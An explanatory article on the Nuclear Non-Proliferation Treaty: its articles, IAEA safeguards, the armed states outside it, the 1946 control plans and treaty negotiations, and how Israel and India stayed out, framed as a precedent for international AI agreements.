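# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the states outside it, and what its record implies for agreement on AI

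## What the treaty requires and who is outside it

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, and almost every state has since become a party by ratifying or acceding to it. Five parties already had nuclear weapons and kept them, while all the others have promised never to acquire any. Four states with nuclear weapons are outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

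### The terms

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven short articles. Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", and from helping, encouraging or inducing any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or obtain them. Article II bars the non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, and from seeking help to make them. Only the nuclear-weapon states promise not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state build a bomb.

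Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet that test, and no other state ever can. The treaty classes a state that exploded its first device after the cut-off as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even though it has nuclear weapons.

Article III requires every non-nuclear-weapon party to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts such material to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. The article also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material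 comes under safeguards. This rule covers sales to states outside the treaty, so it affects them indirectly through their suppliers.

In return for these restrictions, Article IV confirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The right holds only in conformity with Articles I and II, but the text sets no limit on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, or on reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Either process can serve a power programme or yield material for a bomb. On the plain wording, a party may therefore come fairly close to a weapon without breaking any rule, provided it declares its plants and keeps their output in peaceful use.

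Article VI commits every party, not only the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no timetable, and no inspector checks whether anyone is negotiating. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes the expiry and reports that the treaty's review conference that year was the third in a row to close without a final document.

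Article X allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, and must describe the events. The withdrawing state judges whether its own reasons suffice, and UNODA's text of the treaty contains no procedure for the other parties to reject them. The text also does not require the state to return reactors, fuel or know-how it obtained under Article IV. Article X also provided for a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long the treaty should last, and in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

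### Why it binds only those who join

Under the general rule of international law, codified in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty creates duties for a state only with that state's consent. The NPT is worded accordingly, with nearly every duty beginning with "each Party" or with a class of state "Party to the Treaty". India never joined the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty by building a bomb.

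States normally join a treaty in two steps, first signing it and later ratifying it. The NPT closed for signature on the day it entered into force. Under Article IX, a state that had not signed by then may accede at any time. Accession is a single act with the same effect as signing and ratifying. France and China both acceded in 1992.

India, Israel and Pakistan could also join, but only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving up their arsenals and putting all their nuclear material under inspection. To admit them with their weapons, the parties would first have to amend Article IX's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which would be difficult. An amendment needs approval by a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's governing board at the time. A majority that includes all of those states must then ratify it,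 and even then it binds only the parties that have ratified it.

### How safeguards work

Inspection starts from what a state declares. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a state with a comprehensive agreement files an initial report on all its nuclear material and describes each facility's design, including how much material it will hold and how that material will flow through it. Under a rule the Agency's Board approved in 1992, the state must send the first design information as soon as it decides to build a facility. Previously, it could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant was more or less finished. The full procedures begin once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so they don't cover mines and ore.

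The operator of a plant also keeps accounts of its nuclear material. It records what the plant held at the start of a period, what came in and what went out, and then measures what is left. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If the operator measures 108 kg, the missing 2 kg counts as "material unaccounted for". A small gap does not prove theft, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks in pipes, but a state can try to hide a diversion within the measurement error. This is easier at a larger plant, where the same percentage error covers more material. If 800 kg of plutonium passes through in a year, an error of one per cent is 8 kg.

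The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture and are not critical masses.

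The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components, which indicates how quickly inspectors would need to notice the diversion. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take seven to ten days, pure compounds one to three weeks, used fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These estimates assume that the state has its conversion plants ready and has already built and tested the other parts of the bomb.

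A broken seal shows that somebody may have opened a container between visits, and camera footage shows whether anyone moved fuel. During a visit, inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count and measure items, check the seals and take samples for laboratory analysis. They look for known tricks, such as dummy fuel assemblies or material that an operator has borrowed from another site for the inspection. From this and other information, the Agency draws a yearly conclusion about the state. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes this conclusion as an assurance to other governments that the state is keeping its obligations. The IAEA (2025) reported that in 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and drew conclusions for 175 of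 the 190 states where it applied safeguards.

Safeguards are weakest at detecting what a state leaves out of its declaration. A camera in a declared reactor hall can't detect a secret plant elsewhere. Comprehensive safeguards agreements legally cover undeclared material too, and an optional Additional Protocol, first approved in 1997, gives inspectors wider access to look for it.

### What inspectors may see in different states

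How much the Agency can check in a country depends on its agreement with that country. Non-nuclear-weapon parties conclude comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on their territory or under their control. A state may, however, take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the Agency.

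India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements. These list particular reactors, materials or equipment, often because a foreign supplier insisted on inspection as a condition of sale. Inspectors check that nobody diverts or misuses the listed items, but they have no right to ask about unlisted reactors. The IAEA's conclusions for these states for 2024 covered only the material, facilities and other items to which it had applied safeguards, so a state can receive a clean result while expanding its arsenal at other facilities.

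The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, under which each offers some or all of its civil facilities for inspection and the IAEA selects from among them. According to the IAEA, one purpose was to ease concern that inspection would put the other parties' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

Safeguards coverage among the parties is wide but uneven. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Three non-nuclear-weapon parties still lacked the comprehensive agreement that Article III requires. Another thirteen states, with little or no declared nuclear material, had an old form of exemption from inspections and even from submitting an initial report. The IAEA no longer draws any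 conclusion about these thirteen.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

When inspectors find a discrepancy or are denied access, the Agency first asks the state to explain. If the answers do not satisfy the Agency, the Director General reports to its 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can then make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that the state has broken its safeguards agreement. The finding applies to the state's agreement with the Agency, not to the NPT, which has no court or secretariat of its own. The Board can also report the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions.

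No state has a veto on the Board, but the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, each have one in the Council. Any of them can therefore protect another state from Council action. No veto stopped the Council after the Board reported Iran in 2006. It ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed several sanctions resolutions when Iran did not. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran again. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Diplomats cited in The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* said the remaining member could not vote because it was behind with its dues. Russia and China, which can veto new sanctions in the Council,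 then joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis. The Arms Control Association judged action by the Council unlikely.

### Who is outside

The treaty has 191 parties counting North Korea and 190 without it. North Korea declared its withdrawal in January 2003, and the parties have never agreed on whether it complied with Article X. The IAEA avoids the question by counting the instruments of ratification, accession or succession that states have deposited, including North Korea's. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only members of the United Nations that never signed. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has no significant nuclear programme. The other three are holdouts, states that stayed out although they had, or could soon have, the technology that the treaty restricts. Iran was still a party in September 2026, since the treaty requires the safeguards agreement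 over which the Board reported it, as the Arms Control Association notes. Iranian lawmakers have drafted bills on withdrawal, but *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, from the Russian news agency TASS, quotes a senior member of parliament who made their passage depend on a decision by the state's leadership.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimates that in January 2026 India had about 190 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60, and that North Korea had enough fissile material for at least 90. The estimates are based on what observers can see of each state's forces and on how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced. The figure for Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, is especially uncertain. Together the four states hold roughly 510 of the world's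 roughly 12,187 warheads, or about 4 per cent, and parties to the treaty hold the rest.

The legal position differs between states that never join the treaty, parties that cheat and parties that leave. A state that never joins violates nothing, so other governments can only try to persuade it, press it or restrict what it can buy. A party that cheats breaks a commitment, so inspectors can look for violations and the IAEA's Board of Governors can rule on them. The treaty gives parties the right to leave after three months' notice. Once that period ends, a state has no further obligations under the treaty, though it may still have to answer for what it did as a party.

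People planning international agreements on advanced AI study this record because a state able to build the systems an agreement restricts could likewise refuse to join, cheat in secret or withdraw. The NPT is a rare case in which governments have had to deal with all three problems for more than half a century, with a dangerous technology that also has valuable civilian uses.

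## 1945 to 1968: from plans for international control to a treaty with five exceptions

The first proposals for controlling nuclear technology went much further than the NPT. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international body took charge of all work that could lead to a bomb. The offer failed, and over the next two decades governments settled for the smaller aim of limiting the number of states with the bomb.

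### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, worked with Acheson, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

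The consultants rejected the arrangement the NPT now relies on, in which states own their nuclear plants and inspectors check how states use them. They thought it would be very hard to catch a government misusing a lawful uranium mine, and far easier to enforce a ban on national mines, because inspectors who found one would not need to work out its purpose. Under the scheme in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and do all the mining and refining. It would also run all isotope separation plants and all large reactors that produce plutonium. States could operate research reactors, and later power reactors, on fuel leased from the Authority.

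The scheme relied partly on "denaturing" the leased fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out is impossible. The Authority also could not physically stop a government from seizing a plant on its own soil, so the consultants proposed spreading the plants among countries. A seizure would then give a clear warning, and other states would have facilities nearby to fall back on.

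Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the Commission, presented a stricter version on 14 June 1946. In the speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Because that left little time for debate, he wanted the treaty to fix the penalties in advance and to prevent any great power from vetoing them in the Security Council. His plan also left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

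The order of steps favoured the United States. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system, including penalties, was working. Oppenheimer's group had openly acknowledged the advantage in its section on the transition (also reproduced by Atomic Archive), noting that American plants would stay on American soil throughout, so a breakdown would leave the United States well placed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the sequence in Baruch's plan a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what it wanted to know and then halt the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's own Secretary of Commerce, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, and would have to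 give up both first.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone had verified what the Soviet Union was building.

### Why Moscow refused

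The public argument was mostly about the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto mattered little, and several Americans, including Acheson, said so in 1946. If a great power broke the agreement, the only serious sanction was war, and the others could go to war without a vote.

Moscow had weightier reasons for opposing the Baruch Plan. Inspectors would have found the mines and plants that an American air attack would need to hit. The United States and its allies had a majority in the United Nations, so Soviet officials expected the United States to control the Authority in practice. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Cables from Stalin's papers, which the historian David Holloway examined for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security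 Council. Holloway does not take this as a sign that Stalin wanted or expected an agreement. The American delegation had been gaining political advantage from the lack of any inspection in Soviet proposals, and Stalin wanted to stop this. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and knew that Truman would not give up the American ones.

The Commission adopted Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949.

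Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Support in Washington was also thin. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed the Soviet Union could not exploit its low-grade uranium quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, but the difficulty over sequence does not depend on Stalin's private views. Because only one side had the bomb, any timetable would have left one side exposed. The NPT later avoided this difficulty by setting no timetable for the armed states to disarm.

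### From abolition to limits

By late 1953 Britain also had the bomb. That December President Eisenhower gave a speech to the General Assembly that became known as "Atoms for Peace". He proposed an agency to which the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium for use in electricity, medicine and farming. The plan did not require any country to give up weapons. Soviet officials objected the following year that power reactors also produce plutonium, so the programme might spread the means of making bombs. The Soviet Union joined the talks anyway, partly to keep the United States from dominating civilian nuclear energy, and sided with India and other developing countries that opposed strict safeguards.

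The IAEA was founded in 1957. It never held the large store of fuel that Eisenhower had described, and its inspectors could look only at projects that a state or its supplier had put under safeguards. Governments had thus chosen to inspect plants under national control, though Oppenheimer's group had judged that inspection alone would not be enough.

Ireland supplied the basic terms for a treaty. Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* credits its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, with three General Assembly resolutions between 1959 and 1961. The second passed in 1960 by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions, according to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960). The third asked all states to negotiate an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand over weapons or know-how and other states would not make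 or acquire nuclear weapons, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*. The Assembly adopted it on 4 December 1961 by acclamation, a procedure that let Ireland get around French objections, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

The exception for the nuclear-weapon states began with Aiken's text, which divided countries by whether they already had the bomb and included no call for those that did to give it up. Four countries had it at the time, including France, which had tested in 1960.

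John F. Kennedy gave the best-known forecast of how nuclear weapons would spread without restraint. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked whether there was still hope for a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy said he feared that there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). He gave these numbers as a warning in support of test-ban talks, and they proved far too high. Specialists also misjudged particular countries. The Wilson Center notes that State Department analysts at one stage thought West Germany and even Sweden were likely to build the bomb. The gap between Kennedy's figures and the later count is therefore a poor measure of what the treaty achieved, since some of the states that people feared might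 never have built a bomb even without it.

China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Documents at the National Security Archive show that American officials had considered attacking its nuclear sites beforehand and had provisionally ruled it out. After the test, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, what to do about further spread. The committee feared that India or Japan might build nuclear weapons to counter China, and that Pakistan, Israel and Egypt might follow. The members wrote that it would then be unrealistic to expect West Germany to hold back. They advised Johnson to seek the widest possible treaty and to put "strong pressure" on seven countries to join it: West Germany, France, India, Japan, Israel, Egypt and Sweden. Their *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Office of the Historian,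 also warns that other states would not go without nuclear weapons forever if the two superpowers continued their arms race.

Johnson received the report on 21 January 1965 and did not adopt it at once. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had doubts about the recommendations, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and the White House kept the report out of public discussion.

### The dispute over NATO

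The talks took place in Geneva, in a disarmament committee of eighteen states that the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. Five members came from NATO, five from the Soviet bloc, and eight from neither. France did not take its seat and China was not a member, so two of the five future nuclear-weapon states took no part in drafting the terms.

Disagreement over West Germany held up progress until late 1966. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries, including West Germany, to give the allies a share in nuclear defence without bombs of their own. The United States could have vetoed any launch. Some members of Gilpatric's committee thought the fleet might be essential to keep West Germany from building a bomb, while others thought closer consultation would be enough. The Soviet Union saw the fleet as a first step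 towards West German control of nuclear weapons. One delegate in the UN General Assembly named West Germany as the country that really might take an "irreparable step".

The first American draft, of August 1965, allowed a nuclear fleet owned jointly with allies, as long as it did not add to the number of states or organisations that could use nuclear weapons independently. The Soviet draft that followed in September forbade it. Over the next year Johnson gave up the fleet, and by the end of 1966 negotiators had agreed on the ban now in Article I on transferring weapons, or control over them, to any recipient whatsoever. The ban ruled out joint ownership but did not affect American bombs already in Europe under American guard, some of which allied aircraft would carry in a war. The United States told its allies, and let the Soviet government know, that it read the treaty as allowing these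 arrangements because control would pass to an ally only once war had begun, when the treaty would no longer apply. The Soviet government did not contest this reading at the time.

Each superpower made concessions because it wanted the treaty more than what it gave up. The Soviet Union wanted to bind West Germany, a recent enemy with the industry to build a bomb quickly. The United States feared the world the Gilpatric committee had described, in which American influence shrank and any of a dozen local wars might turn nuclear. The committee had also guessed correctly that the Soviet Union felt vulnerable to new nuclear states among its neighbours.

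### What the other states obtained

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical but separate drafts, which let each say that it had negotiated with its own allies. The drafts defined nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This included China, the fifth country to test, and no sixth country had tested by then. Because the date had already passed, it gave countries no reason to rush a test before signing. An explosion is also easier for outsiders to confirm than a hidden stockpile.

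The other governments had asked for more than a ban on new nuclear states. In 1965 they secured a resolution calling for an acceptable balance of duties between states with and without nuclear weapons (UN General Assembly, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*, 1966). They cited it in 1967 when they objected to the treaty drafts, and three articles were changed.

In earlier drafts, Article IV recognised a right to use nuclear energy peacefully and to take part in exchanges of information. After pressure from Mexico and others, it also obliged parties to help with those exchanges, and the final text extended them to equipment and materials. The earlier drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico wanted a separate article on it, which became Article VI, and Sweden got the words "at an early date" added. The non-aligned states also asked for specific steps, such as an end to all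 nuclear tests and to the production of material for bombs, but the superpowers refused to write any of these into the treaty. Italy and West Germany objected to the treaty's unlimited duration in the drafts, and Article X now provided for the conference after twenty-five years. Article X also took its withdrawal clause from the 1963 test-ban treaty, adding a duty to explain the reasons for withdrawal to the Security Council.

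Safeguards took longest to negotiate, and the drafts of August 1967 left the safeguards article, Article III, blank. Six western European countries already had a common inspectorate in Euratom, their nuclear energy community, and the five that would join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states wanted to keep it. The Soviet Union objected that allies would be inspecting one another. A compromise in January 1968 allowed states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, so Euratom could keep its inspectors while the IAEA verified their findings.

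India did not accept the treaty, objecting that it restrained only the states without nuclear weapons. The General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 states abstaining, including India, France, Brazil and Argentina. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

### The slow ratifications

West Germany signed in November 1969 and ratified in May 1975. It had promised its western allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, so the treaty did not require it to give up a lawful weapons programme. Its politicians disliked extending that promise to Moscow with no time limit, and giving up any chance of a share in a European nuclear force. Industry worried that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets or burden German reactor builders with inspections that American and British rivals did not face. Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with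 the Soviet bloc, signed within weeks of becoming chancellor. Ratification then had to wait for Euratom's arrangement with the IAEA, which the parties signed in 1973.

Japan signed in February 1970 but did not ratify until June 1976. Members of the governing party did not want to give up the nuclear option permanently while neighboring China had nuclear weapons, and they doubted that the superpowers would disarm. Japanese companies would not accept closer inspection than their European competitors faced, and the government delayed ratification until the IAEA offered comparable terms.

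The treaty had been in force for five years before the first of the two countries ratified it. It could take effect without them because Article IX required ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states. Meanwhile, neither country built a bomb, and both kept negotiating over the inspections they would accept.

### A bargain or an imposition

Diplomats usually describe the NPT as a bargain in which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Critics have said from the start that the superpowers imposed it. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained in 1967 of atomic complicity between them, and some political scientists have since modelled the treaty as collusion.

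The sequence of the talks supports the critics on the central point. The United States and the Soviet Union settled between themselves the ban on transferring nuclear weapons, and no other government managed to change the division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. A delegate in a committee of the UN General Assembly (1965) had said openly that any treaty would have to rest from the outset on agreement between the nuclear powers. Other governments did bargain over the remaining terms, and those closest to being able to build a bomb gained the most. West Germany, Italy and Japan obtained inspection terms that took effect in their own plants, while the non-aligned states obtained Article VI's commitment to negotiate on disarmament, which nobody enforces.

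## 1958 to 1974: why Israel and India stayed outside

The Gilpatric committee had wanted Johnson to press seven countries, including India and Israel, to join the treaty. The other five eventually joined. India defended its refusal in public for years. Israel voted for the treaty text in the General Assembly in June 1968 but later told the White House in private that it would not sign. By 1968 Israel had the bomb, while India had not decided whether to build one.

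### A secret reactor in the Negev

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, began a nuclear project in the mid-to-late 1950s. Israel's neighbours had gone to war with it at its founding in 1948 and still did not recognise it, and no great power had promised to defend it. Cohen and Burr (2025) write in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* that Israeli leaders saw the project as securing the country's future after the Holocaust.

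In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a reactor, and work began the next year at Dimona, in the Negev desert. The French design included a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. Very few of those who knew of the agreement also knew about the plant.

American diplomats in Tel Aviv first heard of the Dimona project in the summer of 1960, from an American company official, according to Cohen and Burr (2015). That December an intelligence committee in Washington reported that Dimona would have a separation plant, which meant that its purpose was weapons. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, know of no other American report from those years that correctly reached this conclusion without hedging. Later estimates treated the plant as a decision Israel had yet to make, and historians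 cannot say why the earlier finding disappeared. Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science.

President Kennedy insisted on regular visits, and American scientists went to Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. The staff spent weeks before each visit disguising parts of the site. In 1965 the director told the visitors that used fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel kept it and reprocessed the reactor core every six months. Israel completed its plutonium separation plant by 1965 and was producing plutonium for weapons by 1966. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau passed on a report from Tel Aviv sources that the plant existed or was nearly ready, and that Israel could assemble weapons within six to eight weeks. The next American team visited in April and reported that Dimona had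 no such plant, either finished or under construction.

About a month later, as war with its neighbours approached, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices. It had a plan to explode one as a demonstration if the country faced destruction. The plan stayed secret until 2017.

American teams visited Dimona as Israel's guests about once a year. Between visits, no outsider tracked the reactor's fuel, a check that IAEA inspectors depend on. American officials had wanted the IAEA to monitor Dimona, but it never has. In 1969 Israel restricted the American team so tightly that it could not fully examine the site. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) reports that team members complained that the US government was not prepared to support a real inspection.

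Ben-Gurion also asked Kennedy for a security treaty in the spring of 1963, but Kennedy refused. It is hard to know whether a treaty would have changed anything by then, since Israel was about two years from finishing the separation plant.

### What "introduce" meant

Israeli leaders routinely answered American questions by saying that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. They had put this in writing in 1965, and it suited both governments as long as neither had to define "introduce". Signing the NPT would have ended that ambiguity, because Israel would have had to renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors to Dimona.

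In 1968 Israel also wanted to buy fifty American F-4 Phantom jets. Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defense who negotiated the sale, saw a chance to use them as leverage. He proposed that Israel sign and ratify the treaty, let Americans inspect specified sites twice a year, and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons or strategic missiles without American consent.

The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, would accept no verification beyond his government's word. At their meeting on 12 November, he and Warnke argued over what it meant to introduce nuclear weapons. Rabin held that an untested device was not yet a weapon, so a country would introduce nuclear weapons only by testing one. Warnke answered that the United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. Rabin's definition let Israel own any number of untested bombs and still keep its promise. By the end of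 the meeting, according to the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*, Warnke understood that Israel must already have bombs.

The CIA had told President Johnson this in the summer. It had not told Warnke or Secretary of State Rusk, who was still pressing Israel to sign the treaty to prevent what had already happened. After Israeli representatives appealed to the White House, Warnke's superior told him to stop pressing for a signed memorandum. The two sides exchanged letters instead, and Israel got its jets without signing the treaty. In his letter, Rabin repeated the old pledge and added that Israel would not use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Warnke replied that the United States would treat "physical possession and control" of nuclear arms as introducing them; the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reproduces his letter. Rabin then telephoned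 to make sure that the letter did not imply Israeli agreement, and Warnke changed its last sentence.

### The understanding of September 1969

Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, cared less about the treaty. Within weeks he decided that the United States would ratify it, but he forbade his officials to plan any pressure on other countries to do the same. Burr and Cohen (2014) describe a near consensus among his senior officials, including Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird, that the United States should restrain Israel, but Nixon overrode it. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told him in July that Israel would probably have 24 to 30 French missiles by the end of 1970, ten of them with nuclear warheads, according to The Washington Times (2009). In a memorandum that month, *Israeli Nuclear Program*, Kissinger (1969) suggested that Israel might be willing to sign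 if it saw that the treaty's loopholes would let weapons research continue. He also thought it might be too late to stop Israel's programme.

On 29 July two senior officials made three requests of Rabin, according to the State Department's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969). They asked where Israel stood on the treaty and sought an assurance that "not introduce" meant "not possess". The third request concerned missiles. The officials had no leverage because Nixon had refused to withhold the Phantoms, and Rabin left the matter for the two leaders.

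Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir on 26 September. No written record of the meeting has surfaced, and when aides later asked for the minutes, Kissinger noted that he had never seen them. Historians have inferred the terms from what followed. Meir apparently promised that Israel would not test a weapon, declare one or let one become visible, and Nixon ended the pressure. In October Rabin answered that Israel would not become a nuclear power and would decide on the treaty after its elections. In February 1970 he told Kissinger that, in light of the Nixon-Meir conversation, Israel did not intend to sign. The White House stopped the visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to schedule the next visit in June.

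If Israel had openly acquired the bomb, Nixon would have had to either punish a friendly government or accept its new status while West Germany and Japan were still deciding whether to ratify the treaty. Arab governments would also have had a reason to ask Moscow for nuclear protection or start their own programmes. As long as Israel neither tested nor announced anything, American officials could treat the matter as unproven. Kissinger also saw that Rabin's wording would let the administration say, for the record, that Israel had promised to remain a non-nuclear state as the treaty defined one, which gave it a "rationale for standing down". When a congressman asked the State Department in 1975 what it knew about Israeli weapons, its officials chose to say less than the CIA did, because a leaked statement from them "would have the effect of fact".

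Israel still refuses to confirm or deny that it has nuclear weapons. Cohen and Burr write that no American president since 1969 has acknowledged them or pressed Israel to join the treaty. Since the treaty's parties called in 1995 for a ban on such weapons in the region, Israeli governments have kept to the position that regional peace must come first.

Security concerns explain Israel's course better than any rival account. The project began when the country had no protector, and its leaders never sought prestige from a weapon they would not admit to having. To build a bomb so quickly, Israel also needed a foreign supplier, and France provided the reactor and the separation plant before there was a treaty to forbid it.

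### India's search for a guarantee

India had a large civil nuclear programme and a record of campaigning for disarmament. Its first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called in 1954 for an end to nuclear tests. In the autumn of 1962, China defeated India in a war on their Himalayan border. In August 1963, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's Atomic Energy Commission, argued in a secret letter that India should be able to produce a bomb within a few months. According to the summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he wanted to counter the psychological and political effect of a Chinese bomb.

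China carried out its first nuclear test on 16 October 1964. The next day, staff and students at India's National Defence College discussed whether India should build a bomb too, and three quarters were against it. When they discussed it again, within about four weeks, three quarters were in favour, the college's commandant told the Australian diplomat Plimsoll (1964, *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs*). In the foreign ministry, the head of the China division argued for an Indian bomb, and his superiors said nothing in response (Narayanan, 1964, *India and the Chinese Bomb*).

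Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a weapons programme, partly because of the cost. Bhabha claimed that India could build a bomb in eighteen months, and that fifty bombs would cost less than 21 million dollars, a figure that left out the reactors and separation plants. Shastri asked the British government for its own estimate of the cost. He then compromised with the bomb's supporters by allowing a secret project that would enable India to set off a "peaceful" nuclear explosion within six months of a decision to do so. Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives of any kind and stopped the work.

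India wanted another country's protection if it was to go without its own bomb. On the day of the Chinese test, President Johnson had promised strong support against nuclear blackmail to any country that did not seek nuclear weapons. India wanted a firmer commitment, and in April 1967 Indira Gandhi, Shastri's successor, sent her secretary L. K. Jha to Moscow, Paris, Washington and London. India asked for a guarantee from at least the United States and the Soviet Union, covering nuclear threats as well as attacks. The guarantee would apply regardless of the merits of the underlying dispute, and the guarantors would act at once and report to the Security Council afterwards.

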